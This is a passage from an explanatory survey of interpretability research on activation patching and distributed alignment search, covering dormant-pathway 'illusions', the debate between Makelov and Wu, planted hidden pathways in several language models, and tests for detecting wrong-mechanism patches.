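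Changing the model worked about as well. The elastic net, a related method, spreads weight across correlated genes, so its off-manifold values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating what the on-manifold values required took six hours. Neither approach proves that a gene causes the response, because a gene can receive credit just for being correlated with one that does. Researchers would still need to test the highest-ranked genes in the laboratory.

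## Interventions inside language models: right answers through unused pathways

Many feature attributions depend on inputs that would never occur, which lets developers manipulate them. A similar problem arises when researchers explain a network by altering its internal state. Ordinary inputs produce only some of the states a network could be in, just as cameras produce only some of the possible images. An altered state can fall outside this set, and the network may then give the expected answer through a pathway it never normally uses.

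### Activation patching and distributed alignment search

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the output of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's output with the saved one.
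3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component seems to carry information about where the landmark is. But its state may have thousands of entries and carry much other information too. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for the part of the state that carries one particular piece of information. In the simplest case, this part is a single direction *v* of length 1. If *a* is the state in the Eiffel Tower run and *b* the state in the Colosseum run, the patch replaces *b* with

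*b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*) *v*.

The patch copies the value along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradients to find a *v* that makes the patched model give the intended answers. Its usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches that produce the intended answer.

The DAS search resembles an adversarial attack, but it has less freedom because the same direction normally has to work for many pairs of sentences. However, its objective does not require the patched state to be natural.

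### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how interventions can go wrong, using a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if activated. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output.

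For the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit, gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the intended answer, even though the third unit is still 1. The patch works by turning a difference in the disconnected first unit into activity in the dormant second unit. The dormant unit resembles the unused weights in the geometric theory, whose effects never show on real data.

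Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some of the model's components signal whether the repeated name came first or second. They write this signal to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, and later components read it there. An MLP layer between these two groups of components processes each word position separately and seemed to contribute little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in both the residual stream and the MLP layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and how often the model then chose the wrong name, which the patch was designed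 to cause.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it almost halved that preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this layer have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the patch's effect disappeared. They also removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the main reading components ignore, but this made much less difference. They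 therefore consider the residual-stream direction faithful and the MLP direction an illusion. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch does not show that the layer learned anything about names.

Another possible explanation is that the layer contains two directions that carry the signal but normally cancel out, and patching only one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues find this less likely, because their theory predicts a direction of this kind in any MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal.

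They also used patches to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong location for a landmark. Again, the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to rewrite a fact by editing a layer that did not seem to store it. Someone who wants to change the model's answer may not care which pathway the edit uses, but a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

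### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" and regard the results as discoveries about how networks represent information. A natural state usually varies partly in directions that later layers ignore, so they don't find a patch suspicious for involving such directions.

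Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject good explanations. In the copying network, the obviously correct patch changes only the third unit. But the direction it patches also has a disconnected part, since raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output the same. When they remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch keeps only 20% of its effect.

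This figure depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. The vector is shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5 again, but so does the suspect direction after the same treatment. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, a larger share than the correct direction keeps. The test therefore fails to single out the bad direction in this network. Only one direction affects the output, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. This doesn't settle the question for GPT-2, whose MLP layer has a 768-dimensional output.

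Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model solves over 90% of these sentences, so they regard changing 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find the signal. The preference measure can also mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended it by arguing that several components often share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

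The experiments on facts have a clearer weakness. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way of inserting one answer. The name experiment avoids this problem because the researchers tested the directions on new names and sentences.

The copying network also shows that leaving the set of natural states can be harmless. The correct patch produces the state (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because inputs always make the first and third units equal. This mismatch doesn't affect the output because the output doesn't depend on the first unit.

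### When patched states leave the natural region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mixing natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius *r*. A patch takes the first coordinate from one state and the second from another. Measured from the centre of the disc, let those states be (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). The result is (*r*, *r*), at a distance of

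√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2,

or about 1.41*r*, which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every pair of states.

They then tested three methods on large language models: mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of states; reconstruction by sparse autoencoders; and a version of DAS. They compared altered and natural states using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They caution that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

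Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if it does not affect the computation the researcher is making a claim about, and pernicious if it undermines that claim by activating a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. One of their examples is a small network that chooses class A when the total activity of three units is positive. The third unit is inactive for every natural state of either class. But adding the mean difference between the classes to one class B state activates only the third unit, so the network chooses A through a pathway that natural class A states do not use.

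A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same patch can push the decision into a third class when another value is high, even though a natural state with that value would not be in that class. Testing every context is impractical, so a patch that seems harmless in one experiment may have side effects elsewhere.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter for showing only that a patch can control the output, but it matters for explaining how the model normally reaches its answer.

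To keep patched states close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS:

½‖*ĥ* − *h*\*‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*\*)

Here *ĥ* is the patched state and *h*\* is the average of natural states that have the properties the patch should produce. The cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the distance from the natural states without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, using this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the resulting directions worked better on new classes. The loss penalises both harmless and pernicious departures, so the researchers say it reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

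### Hidden pathways planted in four models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) ask whether distance from the natural states can reveal which successful patches used a hidden pathway. Nobody knows which patches did so in an ordinary model, so they planted pathways in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B).

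Each planted unit computes

max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a later MLP layer, *u* is a chosen direction and *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of *u* · *x* on any test sentence. The unit is therefore silent on all the test sentences, and the model answers them as before. A patch that pushes *u* · *x* above *b* activates it.

Some pathways used new units that affected the output directly. Others sent extra input to one existing neuron or to 64 of them. All of these are visible when units are checked individually, because at least one unit can leave its normal range. The hardest to detect were "in-range" pathways, which spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

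In most of the experiments, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several kinds of DAS. Whenever a patch produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

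They scored each detection method with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

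One detector measured the distance from the patched state to its nearest natural neighbour. Another used local PCA, which fits a flat surface to nearby natural states and measures the distance to that surface. On the gender task, both scored below chance for every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. Neither scored above 0.62 on the agreement task. The patches that used planted pathways were often closer to the natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

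Distance was more informative when failed interventions were included, with the same two measures scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at detecting patches whose effect came mostly from a planted pathway. But researchers usually base explanations on successful interventions, where distance was least useful. Closeness to natural states therefore does not show that a patch used the model's own mechanism. Treating closeness as suspicious would not work either, since the scores for agreement in the Pythia models were near chance.

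*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, flags patched states by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is large enough. In Liu and Chen's experiments, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful patches, so such a check could miss wrong mechanisms and flag genuine ones.

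### Testing the computation after the patch

Liu and Chen propose looking further downstream. Their test, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), first records the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run while holding every neuron within its range. The score is

HPC = max(0, *m* − *m*_c) / *m*_typical,

where *m* is the margin by which the patched model prefers its answer, *m*_c is that margin with the neurons held in range, and *m*_typical is the median margin in ordinary runs. If the patch made only harmless changes that later layers ignore, the score is 0.

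For visible pathways, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on both tasks, partly by design, because holding neurons in range nearly switches these pathways off. In-range pathways are a harder test. For those, a variant first moves each later layer's activity towards a flat surface fitted to similar natural activity, so it can also correct unusual combinations. The table compares the methods on the gender task.

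| AUROC, gender task | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, visible pathways | 0.35–0.40 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.35–0.44 | 0.21–0.31 |
| Nearest neighbour, in-range pathways | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| HPC, visible pathways | 0.83–0.87 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.89–0.94 |
| HPC, in-range pathways | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| HPC variant, in-range pathways | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

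The variant worked fairly well on the Pythia models but was close to chance on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B result is less certain because few of its experiments had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. Later layers may also compensate for the restriction, so the lost margin is an imperfect measure.

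### When a search for success becomes an attack

DAS often found the planted pathways by itself. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from those pathways. The share was 6% to 25% with in-range pathways. On the agreement task, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share with visible pathways was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

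Optimising an intervention to produce the right answer can make it behave like an adversarial attack, because gradient search finds whatever changes the answer most easily, whether or not the model normally uses it. High accuracy on new sentences does not rule this out, because a normally unused pathway can work for those too.

Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

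The objective can also exaggerate an effect without any planted pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how patching part of a state can change the output more than patching the whole state. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the rest has an effect of −2, the whole has an effect of 1, and a search that rewards larger effects will favour the first part.

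In one experiment on film reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction found by DAS in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Most of the excess in such experiments disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the whole-state effect instead of rewarding larger effects. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

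Patching a whole component avoids this kind of search, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect includes interactions with other components as well as the component's own contribution. In GPT-2's name task, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid the importance of others.

### Models without planted pathways

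The planted pathways show that this can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied their downstream test to unmodified models. They counted the successes that would lose more than a typical margin if every later neuron stayed in range. With the usual patching methods and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen2.5-7B differed in a more restricted test. This test barred DAS from its original direction and from either the one or the four directions in which natural states vary most. On the agreement task, about 30% of the remaining successes relied on neurons outside their normal range (49 of 154 with one direction of high variation barred, and 47 of 155 with four). In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes relied on such neurons when DAS was barred from its original direction and the single direction of greatest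 variation. The genuine signal in Pythia-6.9B may extend beyond the excluded directions.

All the suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B came from patches at the last word, where whole-state patches produced none. In these cases, the patch pushed normally active neurons too far. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because they cannot switch off an unknown pathway to check. The low rates elsewhere are also uncertain. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways.

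A patch can mislead without using a dormant pathway. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that switches the next verb between "is" and "are". Ordinary sentences activate both directions, but the model never uses gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb. DAS can combine the two directions so that patching the subject's gender seems to control that choice. The researchers found such false links in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear maps to choose the part to patch. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, however complicated, one can match any network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions, so the method no longer tests anything.
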